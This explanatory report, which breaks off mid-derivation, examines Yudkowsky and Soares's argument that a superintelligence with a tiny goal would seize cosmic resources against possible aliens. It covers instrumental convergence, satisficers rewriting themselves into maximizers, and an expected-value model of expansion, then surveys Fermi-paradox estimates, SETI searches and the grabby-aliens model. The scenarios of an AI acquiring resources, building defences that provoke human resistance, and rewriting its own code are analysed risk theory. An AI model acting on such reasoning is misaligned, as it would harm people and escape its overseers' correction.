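# Distant Aliens and an AI's Decision to Acquire Resources: Low Odds, Late Arrival Dates and Goal Horizons

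## Why distant aliens are said to matter to an AI with a modest goal

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. The book's website has longer answers to objections, including a page called *Resources for Chapter 5* that covers hopes that a superintelligence might turn out well for people anyway. One is that the AI might want rather little, get it, and leave everyone else in peace.

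In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that engineers managed to build a superintelligence that cared only that a particular car be red. A can of paint would achieve this goal, but they think the AI could probably still find ways to use more resources. It could put extra energy into making sure that the car really was red, and it could build defenses so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

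They then extend the point from one car to the whole universe. If the AI wishes to defend even one thing "until the end of time", they write, it will prefer to spend the universe's resources on gathering matter and building defenses, in case distant aliens arrive millions of years from now and encroach on its space.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give two reasons, unrelated to aliens, why an AI with a modest goal might keep seeking resources. First, an AI with many preferences needs only one that can never be fully satisfied. A diver who has enough oxygen stops caring about getting more, but if she also wants to improve the world, her preferences taken together have no end point. Second, an AI that is never quite sure it has succeeded can always use more resources to become a little surer. They add that even an AI content with a few solar systems would start its work on Earth and could ruin the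 planet in the process. Their wider conclusion therefore does not depend on aliens. But an AI that cares only about one car has no other preferences to satisfy, so its only remaining reasons to seek more resources are certainty and defense.

The argument about defense predates the book. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) set out the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. He applied it to a superintelligence that cares only about one small volume of space, such as its home planet. He argued that such an agent would still have reason to harvest the cosmos, since it could use the surplus to compute better ways of running its home region and to build ever stronger defenses around it. Bostrom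 did not say in that passage who might attack, but Yudkowsky and Soares name aliens as the threat.

### Bounded goals, maximizers and satisficers

A bounded goal, such as one red car, is one that a finite amount of something would fulfill. Whether an AI ever stops working on such a goal depends on how it pursues it. A bounded-goal maximizer keeps raising the probability of success, no matter how high it already is. A satisficer stops once it has met a set standard, such as a 99% probability of success. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gives the example of an agent that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine. It meets this target once it is 90% sure that it has built ten, since the expected number is then nine.

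It may seem odd that a maximizer with a bounded goal has anything left to do after the paint dries. Soares explained why in a 2017 talk at Google, which MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. His example is the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. Imagine that Mickey programs the broom with a score:

- 1 if the cauldron is full
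- 0 if the cauldron is empty

The program looks for the action with the highest expected score, which is the sum of each possible score times its probability. The score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, so the expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. A second cauldron or an overflowing one adds nothing to the score. But the broom can never raise the probability all the way to 1. There might be a leak, for example, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Even at 99.9%, the broom will use any available resources to raise the probability further, so it keeps fetching water. Soares calls goals like this open-ended, although they look like limited tasks.

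People may call a goal modest because it is bounded in quantity, time or effort. A bound on quantity limits how much of something the goal calls for. A bound on time limits how far into the future the goal reaches, which is the agent's goal horizon. A bound on effort limits how hard the agent will work, through either a fixed limit or a standard of success at which it stops. A goal can have any one of these bounds without the others, as a few versions of the red-car goal show.

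| Goal | Bound on quantity | Bound on time | Bound on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make as many red cars as possible | No | No | No |
| Make as many red cars as possible by noon on Friday | No | Yes | No |
| Keep this one car red forever, with the highest possible probability | Yes | No | No |
| Have this one car red at noon on Friday, with the highest possible probability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reach a 99% probability that this one car is red at noon on Friday, then stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |

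The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe wants to keep one car red forever, with the highest possible probability. Its goal is tiny in quantity but unlimited in duration and in the probability it seeks, and the alien argument applies to that combination. Soares adds in his talk that a system whose overall goal is a limited task may still contain subprocesses that maximize something else, such as the efficient use of memory.

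### The case that a "lazy" AI is hard to get

If the trouble comes from an AI trying too hard, an obvious remedy is to build one that doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this proposal briefly in *Can we just make it lazy?* and more fully in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*.

Part of Yudkowsky and Soares's answer is commercial. AI companies compete, customers do not want a system that is lazy about their requests, and tenacious agents make money. But they do not rely on this, because a large international project could conceivably be willing to pay for a safer machine. Such a project could train an AI on practice problems and penalize it for doing more than a problem required or persisting too long. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the result would be "something like a surface patch", with the AI talking like an easily satisfied person and turning down some invitations to overdo things.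 They doubt that this disposition would last once developers had made the system capable of curing cancer and it had begun to reflect on and modify itself.

Their main reason is simplicity. A rule such as "push the world in this direction" is short, while the lazy version needs several clauses: push a little, do not push too much, do not build anything else that pushes harder, and do not work too hard at pushing by exactly the right amount. They read the research so far as showing that the short rule keeps turning out to be the simpler and more stable structure for planning. This is a forecast from theory, and they describe no experiment in which a trained system stopped being lazy.

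They also argue that real laziness would not be safe. A person who hates doing more work than necessary, and who could easily create an energetic servant to do all of it, would create the servant. Similarly, a lazy AI might build a harder-working AI, or "cure" its own laziness, if that took little effort.

Armstrong states this argument more exactly. If an agent values *U*, the expected value of *U* is at least as high in a world with an agent that maximizes *U* as in one with an otherwise equal agent that satisfices, because the maximizer always makes the best decision and the satisficer sometimes does not. A satisficer that can rewrite its own code therefore has a simple way to meet its standard, which is to turn itself into a maximizer.

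One of Armstrong's readers gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its standard only by becoming a maximizer. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips. On a game show, she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins the toss, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, he offers her ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and could expect nine. Other readers objected that a satisficer whose prospects already meet its standard has no need to rewrite itself. Armstrong agreed that such an agent might stay as it was, but his point was that its rule doesn't forbid the change.

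### The argument in six premises

Yudkowsky and Soares put the alien argument into a single sentence. Written out for an AI with a bounded goal, it has six premises.

1. The AI maximizes the probability that it will achieve its goal.
2. The goal reaches far into the future.
3. Aliens may arrive within that reach.
4. With more resources, the AI would be less likely to lose what it wants to keep.
5. Acquiring those resources costs the goal less than it gains.
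6. The AI must start now, because a later start would come too late or do less good.

If all six hold, an AI that cares about one car begins at once to gather resources on the largest scale it can manage.

The case against lazy AI bears on premise 1, because a satisficer, an AI that settles for a good enough result, need not follow the argument to its conclusion. Bostrom attaches a condition to the premise in a note about an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. He writes that it would keep testing and retesting its paperclips as long as no other action had a higher expected utility, meaning a better score by the AI's own measure. The condition requires that nothing better compete for the AI's time and materials.

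Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, explains why premise 2 is stated separately. Maximizing gives an agent a motive to remake the universe only if the agent gives enough weight to very distant outcomes. For example, a person who cares most about winning her current timed chess game should not spend that time accumulating resources to invest in better chess-playing.

A mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) supports Premise 4. The model divides a universe into regions and lets an agent spend resources in each of them. In the model, extra resources only add to the agent's options, so they never hurt, and they help whenever the best available plan requires them. According to the paper, the model can handle other agents only if the agent has some general way of predicting what its actions will lead to in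 regions where those others live. This limit matters when the other agents are aliens.

The same model bears on premise 5. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a course of action that uses some resources for a while but later returns them and yields more. Making solar panels, for example, takes energy, but the panels eventually produce more than was used to make them. They prove that if such gains from a region would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes resources from that region, even when the agent has no interest in the region itself. The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, provided that the gain outweighs this concern. The theorem assumes premise 1, since the agent is defined as a maximizer.

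Bostrom supports premise 5 with a physical argument. Once an agent can build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that repair and copy themselves, it can colonize a large part of the observable universe using only the resources needed for a single successful launch. Expansion would then be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of little use. He adds that discounting, giving less weight to later outcomes, would not by itself end the expansion. For a probe that leaves 100 million years from now, discounting shrinks the present value of both the resources spent on the launch and those the probe will collect. However, his estimate of the resources needed assumes that no intelligent life already occupies the territory.

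For premise 6, Bostrom observes that an agent that starts late may find nothing left to colonize because competitors have already secured the resources within reach. He also warns that the possible existence of other powerful agents complicates the whole argument for resource acquisition, through strategic considerations that "we do not currently fully comprehend".

These premises depend on two estimates about aliens. The first is the probability that other civilizations exist within reach, which is used in premise 3 and also determines the size of the gain in premise 5. The second is the date when an expanding civilization would arrive. This date connects premise 2 with premise 3, since an arrival matters to the AI only if it falls within the goal horizon. It also affects premise 6, because it determines how much time the AI has to prepare.

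### Credence and expected value

The AI's credence (its degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that aliens will arrive affects its decision through expected value. In an example with invented figures, the outcome is worth 1 if the car stays red and 0 if it does not. The AI has a credence of 1% that aliens will arrive within its goal horizon, an undefended car would be lost if they arrived, and nothing else threatens the car. If the AI does nothing, the expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.

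Suppose that with the resources of many star systems the AI could repel half of all arrivals. This would save the car in half of that 1% of cases, a gain of 0.005. Suppose also that gathering the resources carries a 0.1% risk to the car, perhaps because it provokes people into fighting the AI. The expected value of expansion is then about 0.99 + 0.005 − 0.001 = 0.994. This is higher than 0.99, so a maximizer expands. A satisficer with a standard of 99% has already met it and does not need to expand.

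If the credence were 0.1% instead of 1%, the same defenses would gain only 0.0005 and would still cost 0.001, and the maximizer would stay at home as well. In general, expansion pays when

*p* × *r* > *c*

where *p* is the credence that aliens arrive within the goal horizon, *r* is the share of the resulting losses that extra resources would prevent, and *c* is the risk that acquiring them adds. Premises 2 and 3 concern *p*, premise 4 concerns *r*, and premise 5 is the inequality itself. Premise 6 adds a comparison between dates, since *r* and *c* may both change if the AI waits.

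This report assumes that if aliens arrive and the AI can't fend them off, its goal is lost. This is the assumption most favorable to the argument. Contact might instead be peaceful. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, agents trade and cooperate as long as they gain more that way than by taking resources by force.

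## How likely other civilizations are when the sky looks empty

The alien argument depends on *p*, the AI's credence that aliens will arrive while its goal still matters. Astronomers mostly estimate how many civilizations exist and do not estimate *p*. The statement "aliens exist" can also mean at least four things, which have different implications for an AI guarding a car on Earth.

| Claim | Why it matters to an AI guarding something on Earth |
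|---|---|
| Another civilization is active in our galaxy now | It is near enough to travel here |
| Another civilization has existed in our galaxy at some time | If it died out it cannot arrive, but it would show that civilizations do arise here |
| Another civilization exists now somewhere in the observable universe | It may be too far away ever to arrive |
| Another civilization will appear later, within reach of Earth | It could arrive if the AI's goal lasts long enough |

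The observable universe is the region whose light has had time to reach us. Because space is expanding, many galaxies in that region are already too distant for anything leaving them now to ever reach us. An AI that wants its car red forever should therefore care about civilizations in our galaxy today and any that will appear within reach later. Dead or unreachable civilizations matter to it only as evidence of how often civilizations arise.

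### The Drake equation

Most estimates of the number active in our galaxy use an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in the 1960s:

*N* = *R* × *fp* × *ne* × *fl* × *fi* × *fc* × *L*

- *N* is the average number of civilizations in the galaxy that we could detect at any one time
- *R* is the number of stars that form each year
- *fp* is the fraction of stars with planets
- *ne* is the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets
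- *fl* is the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins
- *fi* is the fraction of those on which intelligence evolves
- *fc* is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable
- *L* is the number of years for which they stay detectable

Astronomers know *R* fairly well and have found that most stars have planets, but they have almost no data on the last four factors. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, collected published values of *N* that range from 0.0003 to 100 million.

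Kipping and Lewis (2024) point out in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* that the first six factors multiply to a birth rate, the number of new civilizations per year. *N* is then the birth rate times the average lifetime. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, uses this to show that far more civilizations can have existed over the galaxy's history than exist now. If one civilization appears each year, which he calls an optimistic assumption, and each lasts 1,000 years, about 1,000 would be active today, and the nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away. But about 10 billion would have appeared over the galaxy's history, at roughly a tenth of its stars.

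At the same rate, another million would appear in the next million years. An AI with an endless goal would have to account for all of them, so the birth rate matters more to it than *N* does.

### Replacing single guesses with ranges

If *N* is large, it is hard to explain why we have found no sign of other civilizations. This conflict is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where are they?" at Los Alamos in 1950. Sandberg and colleagues argue that it comes from the way people use the Drake equation. Most people put in a single number for each factor, as if they knew its exact value.

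They demonstrate the effect with an invented case in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilization arises around a given star. Each factor is unknown but equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The usual method sets each one to the midpoint, 0.1, which makes the chance per star one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it holds none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

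Sandberg and colleagues instead had a computer draw each factor at random from its range, multiply the nine draws, and repeat this many times. The galaxy came out empty 21.45% of the time. The average number of civilizations is still 100, but the median is only about nine, because a minority of very crowded galaxies pulls the average up. A few low factors are enough to leave a galaxy empty. If two of the nine are 0.01 instead of 0.1, the expected number drops from 100 to 1, and if a third is also 0.01, it drops to 0.1.

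They then applied the method to the published literature, where 64% of the estimates of *N* are above 100. If any of those estimates were exactly right, an empty galaxy would be extremely unlikely. They repeatedly drew one published value at random for each factor and multiplied the values. The median *N* was still 100 and the mean was 53 million. But *N* was below 1 in 30% of the draws, which they count as being alone in the galaxy, and below one ten-billionth in 10%, which they count as being alone in the observable universe. Both percentages are rough, with confidence intervals of 27% to 52% for the galaxy and 0.2% to 20% for the observable universe.

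Finally, the team replaced the published guesses with their own ranges for what science currently knows. For most factors these are modest. The fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, for example, runs from 0.01 to 1. The exception is the origin of life. They calculate the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins as

*fl* = 1 − e^(−*λVt*)

where *λ* is how often life starts per unit of volume and time, *V* is the volume of suitable chemicals on the planet, and *t* is the time available. They think that *t* is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 and *V* by a factor of at least 10²⁰. The uncertainty about *λ* is far larger, because the chance of assembling a working molecule by luck may fall exponentially with the molecule's size. Altogether they allow for 200 orders of magnitude (powers of ten). They represent this with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on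 one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

With these ranges, the mean of *N* is 27 million and the median is 0.32. The credence that we are alone rises to 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

The result comes mostly from the width of that one curve. About 42% of the curve lies below one origin of life per 10 billion habitable planets. Even when Sandberg and colleagues set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, they still find a 41% chance of an empty galaxy and a 32% chance of an empty observable universe. A reader who thinks that life starts easily can therefore reject the result. Crawford lists life's early appearance on Earth among the reasons to expect life elsewhere. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a selection effect weakens this evidence. If intelligence takes billions of years to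 evolve, observers will mostly find themselves on planets where life happened to begin early, however rare such planets are.

### How much silence should lower the estimate

None of these figures yet uses the fact that nobody has detected another civilization. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence in light of evidence, gives the correction:

Pr(*N* | nothing found) = Pr(nothing found | *N*) × Pr(*N*) / Pr(nothing found)

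An observer multiplies her credence in each value of *N* by how likely silence would be if that value were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The size of the change depends on how good the search was. Suppose she starts with a 50% credence that a region contains a civilization, and a search of the region finds nothing.

| Chance that the search would have found a civilization there | Her credence afterwards |
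|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 99% | 1% |

A search can also fail for a reason that affects every observation at once. For example, all aliens might hide, or they might all use technology we can't recognize. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of such a failure, even the 99% search lowers her credence only to about 17%.

Sandberg and colleagues applied the rule to four kinds of silence.

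| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None (their starting point) | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization around 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide engineering in other galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have ever reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row is so strong because most published estimates of the time needed to settle the galaxy are around 10 million years, and the galaxy is billions of years old. If even a few civilizations had spread and stayed, they should have been here long ago. This row is also the most relevant to the alien argument, since a civilization that never leaves home cannot threaten a car on Earth. One weakness is that humans could not have evolved on a planet that settlers had already taken, so we would see an unsettled Earth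 either way.

In these calculations, silence cuts the median for *fl* by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but it cuts the median lifetime of civilizations by no more than a factor of about 2. Silence is therefore mainly evidence that life seldom begins, and that applies to future civilizations as much as to present ones.

### What searches have found

The row on galaxy-wide engineering comes from searches for heat. A civilization that collects starlight has to release that energy again, mostly as infrared light. A Dyson sphere is a swarm of solar collectors around a star, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who described it in 1960. A civilization that uses the power of a whole galaxy is "Type III" on a scale the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964.

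The best-known search, the Ĝ (or G-HAT) survey, used NASA's infrared space telescope WISE. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), Roger Griffith and colleagues examined about 100,000 galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues report that none had a Type III civilization using more than 85% of the starlight, and that only a few were consistent with more than 50%. The limits are loose because matter around giant black holes and dust warmed by young stars glow at the same wavelengths as a civilization's waste heat would.

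Later work has tightened these limits in two ways. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, treated all the infrared light they measured from about 19,600 galaxies as if it might be artificial, which gives an upper limit on each galaxy's artificial waste heat. They conclude that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies could be turning 21% or more of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at around room temperature. This percentage depends on the sample size. If a fraction *f* of galaxies were doing this, the chance of finding none among *n* galaxies would be about e^(−*fn*), which falls to 5% when *fn* is 3. The upper limit on *f* is therefore about 3/*n*.

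Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) object in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* that this method cannot identify a candidate because it never separates artificial heat from natural heat. The method also removes galaxies whose infrared colors resemble those of active black holes or bursts of star formation, and a real Type III galaxy might have similar colors. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but found nearly identical limits when they included those galaxies.

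Curtis and colleagues instead studied only 129 galaxies, but modeled each one's stars, dust and black hole in detail. They tested the method by adding fake swarms to the data. In galaxies with little star formation, it could detect swarms that captured as little as 4–5% of the starlight. They found no real swarms. Because the sample is small, they can conclude only that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms capturing 25% of the light.

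Both results are evidence against galaxies that someone has already filled with collectors, but much weaker evidence against a civilization that uses only a small share of its galaxy's light. They also show galaxies as they were when the light left them, which was roughly 280 million years ago for the typical galaxy in Huang and colleagues' sample. Crawford cites recent work suggesting that abandoned swarms eventually grind themselves to dust, so an old swarm might no longer be there to detect.

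Radio searches for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) look for signals, which a civilization can send without ever traveling. They have ruled out some extreme cases. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) finds at most about one very narrow-band beacon per million galaxies, counting only beacons whose power is at least halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between that of a star and that of a galaxy. For ordinary transmitters, the searches have barely begun. A signal might come from any direction, at any frequency, strength and time. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) calculates the fraction of these possibilities that large radio programs had covered, and compares it to a large hot tub or small swimming pool of water out of all the Earth's oceans.

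*A SETI Survey of the Vela Region using the Murchison Widefield Array* (2020) later raised the record for a single search almost a hundredfold, to about 2 parts in 10¹⁶. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) points out that this measure counts every part of the search space equally, including parts where a signal is very unlikely. Searches may therefore have covered a larger fraction of the useful space than these figures suggest, although nobody knows how much larger.

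### Models in which radio silence is expected

A search that covers so little should hardly change anyone's mind, and the model in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) supports a similar conclusion in a different way. Each habitable planet in the model moves at random times through four stages, which are no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which it can send and receive signals. It can also fall back to an earlier stage. Earth has been listening for only about 65 years, so contact requires a planet within 500 light-years that was in its Space Age at the right time for its signals to reach us during those years.

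Spahn and Teufl first tried values based partly on Earth's history. They assumed that life takes 500 million years to begin and another 4 billion to become intelligent, that a Space Age lasts 1,000 years, and that 20% of stars have a habitable planet. These values gave a chance of about 23% that contact would have happened by now. But when they lowered the chance that intelligent and Space Age life falls back from 10% to 1%, contact became close to certain.

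They therefore ran the model with 100,000 random combinations of values. Even with habitable planets around 60% of stars, the median chance of contact was under 42%. When they kept only the combinations in which planets take about as long as Earth did to reach a Space Age, the median was under 6%. On this model, we should expect silence even if life is common.

The result depends on ranges that Spahn and Teufl admit are arbitrary. One of them, which matters a great deal to the alien argument, caps the average Space Age at 10,000 years. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a civilization that crossed it would have to last far longer. The model therefore mostly leaves out the civilizations that an AI would have reason to fear.

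Civiletti (2025), in *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI*, reaches the opposite conclusion with a simpler model. He treats the galaxy as a flat disk and assumes that we detect any signal passing Earth, however far it has come. If one civilization appears each year and each transmits for about 630 years, around 630 are active at any time. Each has about a 0.75% chance that its signal is passing Earth now, so the chance that we detect at least one is better than 99%.

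The main difference between the two models is how far away we could detect a signal. By Spahn and Teufl's formula, there are about 2 million stars within 500 light-years. If Civiletti's 630 civilizations were spread evenly over 100 billion stars, the chance that one was within that distance would be a little over 1%. Silence would then be normal if we could detect signals only within 500 light-years, but astonishing if we could detect them from anywhere in the galaxy. Present searches cannot detect every signal from across the galaxy, so the shorter range is closer to our situation, and radio silence should lower *p* only slightly.

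### Rarity or hiding

The absence of visitors is harder to explain away. Crawford argues that if civilizations had been common over the galaxy's history, at least one should have taken over Earth, and we know that none did because life here has evolved without interruption for billions of years. He thinks the only good explanations are that civilizations have always been very rare or that they are deliberately leaving us alone. The astronomer John Ball proposed the second idea in 1973 and called it the zoo hypothesis. Crawford finds no persuasive evidence that unidentified objects reported in the sky are alien visitors.

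Crawford himself thinks that the zoo hypothesis fails if civilizations are common, because he sees no reason to expect them all to follow the same rule. In his optimistic case, 10 billion civilizations have existed, so even if only one in a million broke the rule, 10,000 would have broken it. Sandberg and colleagues make the same objection to the idea that civilizations always destroy themselves, because the paradox would remain if only 99% did. One powerful civilization might enforce the zoo rule on all the others, but Kipping and Lewis consider it highly contrived to suppose that a single culture could hold together across a galaxy when no message can travel faster than light.

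The zoo hypothesis is difficult to test because successful hiding looks exactly like absence. Every search would miss the hidden civilizations, so by Bayes' rule, the weight someone gives the hypothesis limits how far silence can lower her credence that other civilizations exist. Crawford suggests two ways to look for evidence. Spacefaring civilizations would shed tiny specks of manufactured material, and some of these might drift between the stars and settle in the dust on the Moon. Hidden civilizations would also find it hard to conceal the living planets they came from. If astronomers found many planets rich in life but no technology, that might be a hint that someone was hiding, although it could also mean that intelligence seldom evolves.

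Kipping and Lewis support rarity with a more abstract argument. Imagine trying to dissolve an unknown chemical in a row of beakers of water. It will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none, because a result of about half would require conditions to be balanced on a knife edge. They apply this to places where a civilization might live. If *b* is the rate at which civilizations appear in each empty place, divided by the rate at which existing ones die out, then in the long run the fraction of places occupied is

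*F* = *b* / (1 + *b*)

The occupied fraction is about 1% when *b* is 0.01 and about 99% when *b* is 100. It is between 10% and 90% only when *b* is between about 0.1 and 9. If *b* could be anywhere in a range of 40 orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely, the chance of a fraction between 10% and 90% would be about 5%.

Kipping and Lewis rule out a crowded galaxy because we see no sign of one and because Earth had no technology for almost all of its history. That leaves a nearly empty galaxy as the most likely case. The argument assumes that the number of civilizations has settled into a steady state. They also accept that a crowded universe could fit what we see in one case, if civilizations are rare but expand quickly and we live in a region they haven't reached yet.

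If the zoo hypothesis is true, *p* may be high, but that does not make acquiring resources more attractive. Crawford estimates that if technology usually takes as long to develop as it did on Earth, other civilizations would on average be 2.5 billion years ahead of us. A few more star systems would hardly help an AI defend itself against such neighbors, so *r*, the share of losses that extra resources would prevent, would be close to zero. Taking over other stars might also give neighbors that had long left Earth alone a reason to intervene, which would add to *c*, the risk that comes with acquiring the resources.

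## A model of when expanding civilizations would meet

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that gives dates for when expanding civilizations would meet. An AI could not work out when one might reach its car from the number of civilizations alone. Robin Hanson is an economist and none of his three co-authors is an astronomer, but the *Astrophysical Journal* published the paper after peer review.

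They sort civilizations into two kinds. Loud civilizations expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they take over. Quiet civilizations lack at least one of these traits. The model follows only the loud kind, which the authors nickname "grabby". By definition, these expanding civilizations:

- spread in every direction at one common speed until they run into each other
- clearly change the look of the space they hold
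- appear more often as the universe ages, but never inside space that another one already holds
- never die out unless another one displaces them

The second and third properties exclude the zoo hypothesis by assumption, since nobody could live inside such a civilization's territory without noticing it.

### Hard steps

The rate at which expanding civilizations appear comes from an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Before a planet produces a civilization, evolution has to complete a series of steps, such as the origin of life and the first complex cells. Each step happens at random, and some are so unlikely that they would normally take much longer than the planet stays habitable. These are the hard steps. If there are *n* of them, with average waiting times *a₁* to *aₙ*, the chance that all of them happen in order within the available time *T* is about

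*T*ⁿ / (*n*! × *a₁* × *a₂* × … × *aₙ*)

The waiting times determine how rare success is, but how the chance grows with time depends only on *n*, the number of hard steps. This relationship is called the hard-steps power law. With six steps, for example, doubling the available time multiplies the chance by 2⁶, or 64.

Cancer researchers have used the same law since 1953. A human cell usually needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, each of which would normally take longer than a lifetime. But a person has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer. In Carter's model, planets take the place of cells.

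The model also gives a way to count the steps. On the few planets where every hard step succeeds in time, the steps take equally long on average, even if some are far harder than others. The time left over at the end has the same average length. With *n* steps, each of these intervals is therefore *T*/(*n* + 1). Hanson and colleagues apply this to Earth, which they expect to be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total:

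- Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12.5 hard steps.
- Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests 3.9.

They take 6 as a cautious middle estimate and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible. Two intervals from a single planet can't narrow the range much further.

### Why humanity looks early

About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly two thousand times longer. If planets around these stars can host life, the power law makes them far more likely to produce civilizations. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth has a million times Earth's chance of producing one. Most civilizations should therefore appear in the very distant future.

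Hanson and colleagues calculated where today's date falls among the dates at which advanced life should appear. They varied the history of star formation, the number of hard steps and the longest time a planet can stay habitable. If small stars are as suitable as large ones and some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are always among the earliest 1%. With six hard steps, we are among the earliest 11% even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years.

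Without the power law, humanity's date may not be puzzling. Before Hanson's group, the physicist S. Jay Olson had modeled expanding civilizations as appearing at a rate that followed the formation of Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars, with a delay for evolution. In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion of life* (2015), the average civilization appears when the universe is between 14.9 and 17.1 billion years old, if expanding civilizations don't prevent others from appearing. The universe is now 13.8 billion years old, so humanity would be slightly early, but not surprisingly so. Humanity looks strikingly early only if advanced life requires hard steps and can also arise around small, long-lived stars.

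Expanding civilizations would explain why humans appeared so early. If they fill the universe within a few billion years and prevent new civilizations from arising in the space they hold, a civilization like ours can only appear before then. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how this deadline fits with the hard-steps argument. Hard steps would lead us to expect humans to arise late in Earth's habitable period, as they did, and the deadline explains why they still arose very early in the lifetime of the stars.

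Hanson and colleagues treat our early date as evidence that expanding civilizations exist. The main rival explanation is that planets around small stars are unsuitable for advanced life, for instance because of stellar flares. Hanson's team replies that this explanation works only if advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's.

### Fitting the three parameters

In the model, the chance that an expanding civilization has appeared in a given region by time *t* is (*t*/*k*)ⁿ, as long as no other civilization has taken the region first. The constant *k* sets how common such civilizations are. The model has three parameters, *n*, *k* and the expansion speed *s*, and a separate observation fixes each one.

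| Parameter | Observation used | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power *n* | The timing of events in Earth's history | 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| Constant *k* | Today's date | The birth rate to within about a factor of two |
| Speed *s* | No alien territory is visible in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

To estimate *k*, Hanson and colleagues make their boldest assumption, that humanity has some chance of giving rise to an expanding civilization within about 10 million years. Today's date would then be a random sample from the dates at which such civilizations begin. They argue that this holds even if our descendants never expand, just as someone on a strange planet could estimate its gravity from how high she thinks she could jump, without jumping.

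Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, uses our arrival date more cautiously, only to set an upper limit on the birth rate of expanding civilizations. If they were too common, they would already have filled most of the universe, and we would be an implausibly late arrival. Below that limit, he thinks the birth rate is uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

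Hanson's team then simulated possible histories of the universe. Each run scattered 100 million possible births of civilizations through a box of space and time, with later births more likely according to the power law. It then went through them in order and deleted any that fell in territory an earlier civilization had already reached. To convert the results to years, the team assumed that our date was equally likely to hold any place in the order of the remaining births.

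In these simulations, expanding civilizations hold on average between a third and a half of the universe when a new one begins. Grabby Aliens (2021), the team's press release, gives a rate of about one expanding civilization per million galaxies. According to the paper, a cube 3.26 billion light-years on a side contains about 70 million galaxies, so neighbors would typically be about 800 million light-years apart.

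### Why an empty sky says little about fast expanders

Aliens could hold that much of the universe without our seeing them because of a selection effect. A civilization that expands at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after its light does. If we could see one, it would probably have reached us already, and we would not be here to look.

Olson derives the size of this effect. Let *v* be the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and let *M* be the average number of expanding civilizations whose birth lies close enough, or far enough in the past, for its light to have reached us. A frontier covers only a fraction *v* of the distance that light does. In three dimensions, the frontiers of only *v*³ × *M* of these civilizations would have reached us on average. This gives two probabilities:

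- The chance that no frontier has reached us is e^(−*v*³*M*). This must equal 1 − *h*, where *h* is the share of the universe that expanders already hold.
- The chance that we see none of the others is e^(−(1 − *v*³)*M*).

Combining them to remove *M* gives the chance that a civilization in unclaimed space can see at least one expander:

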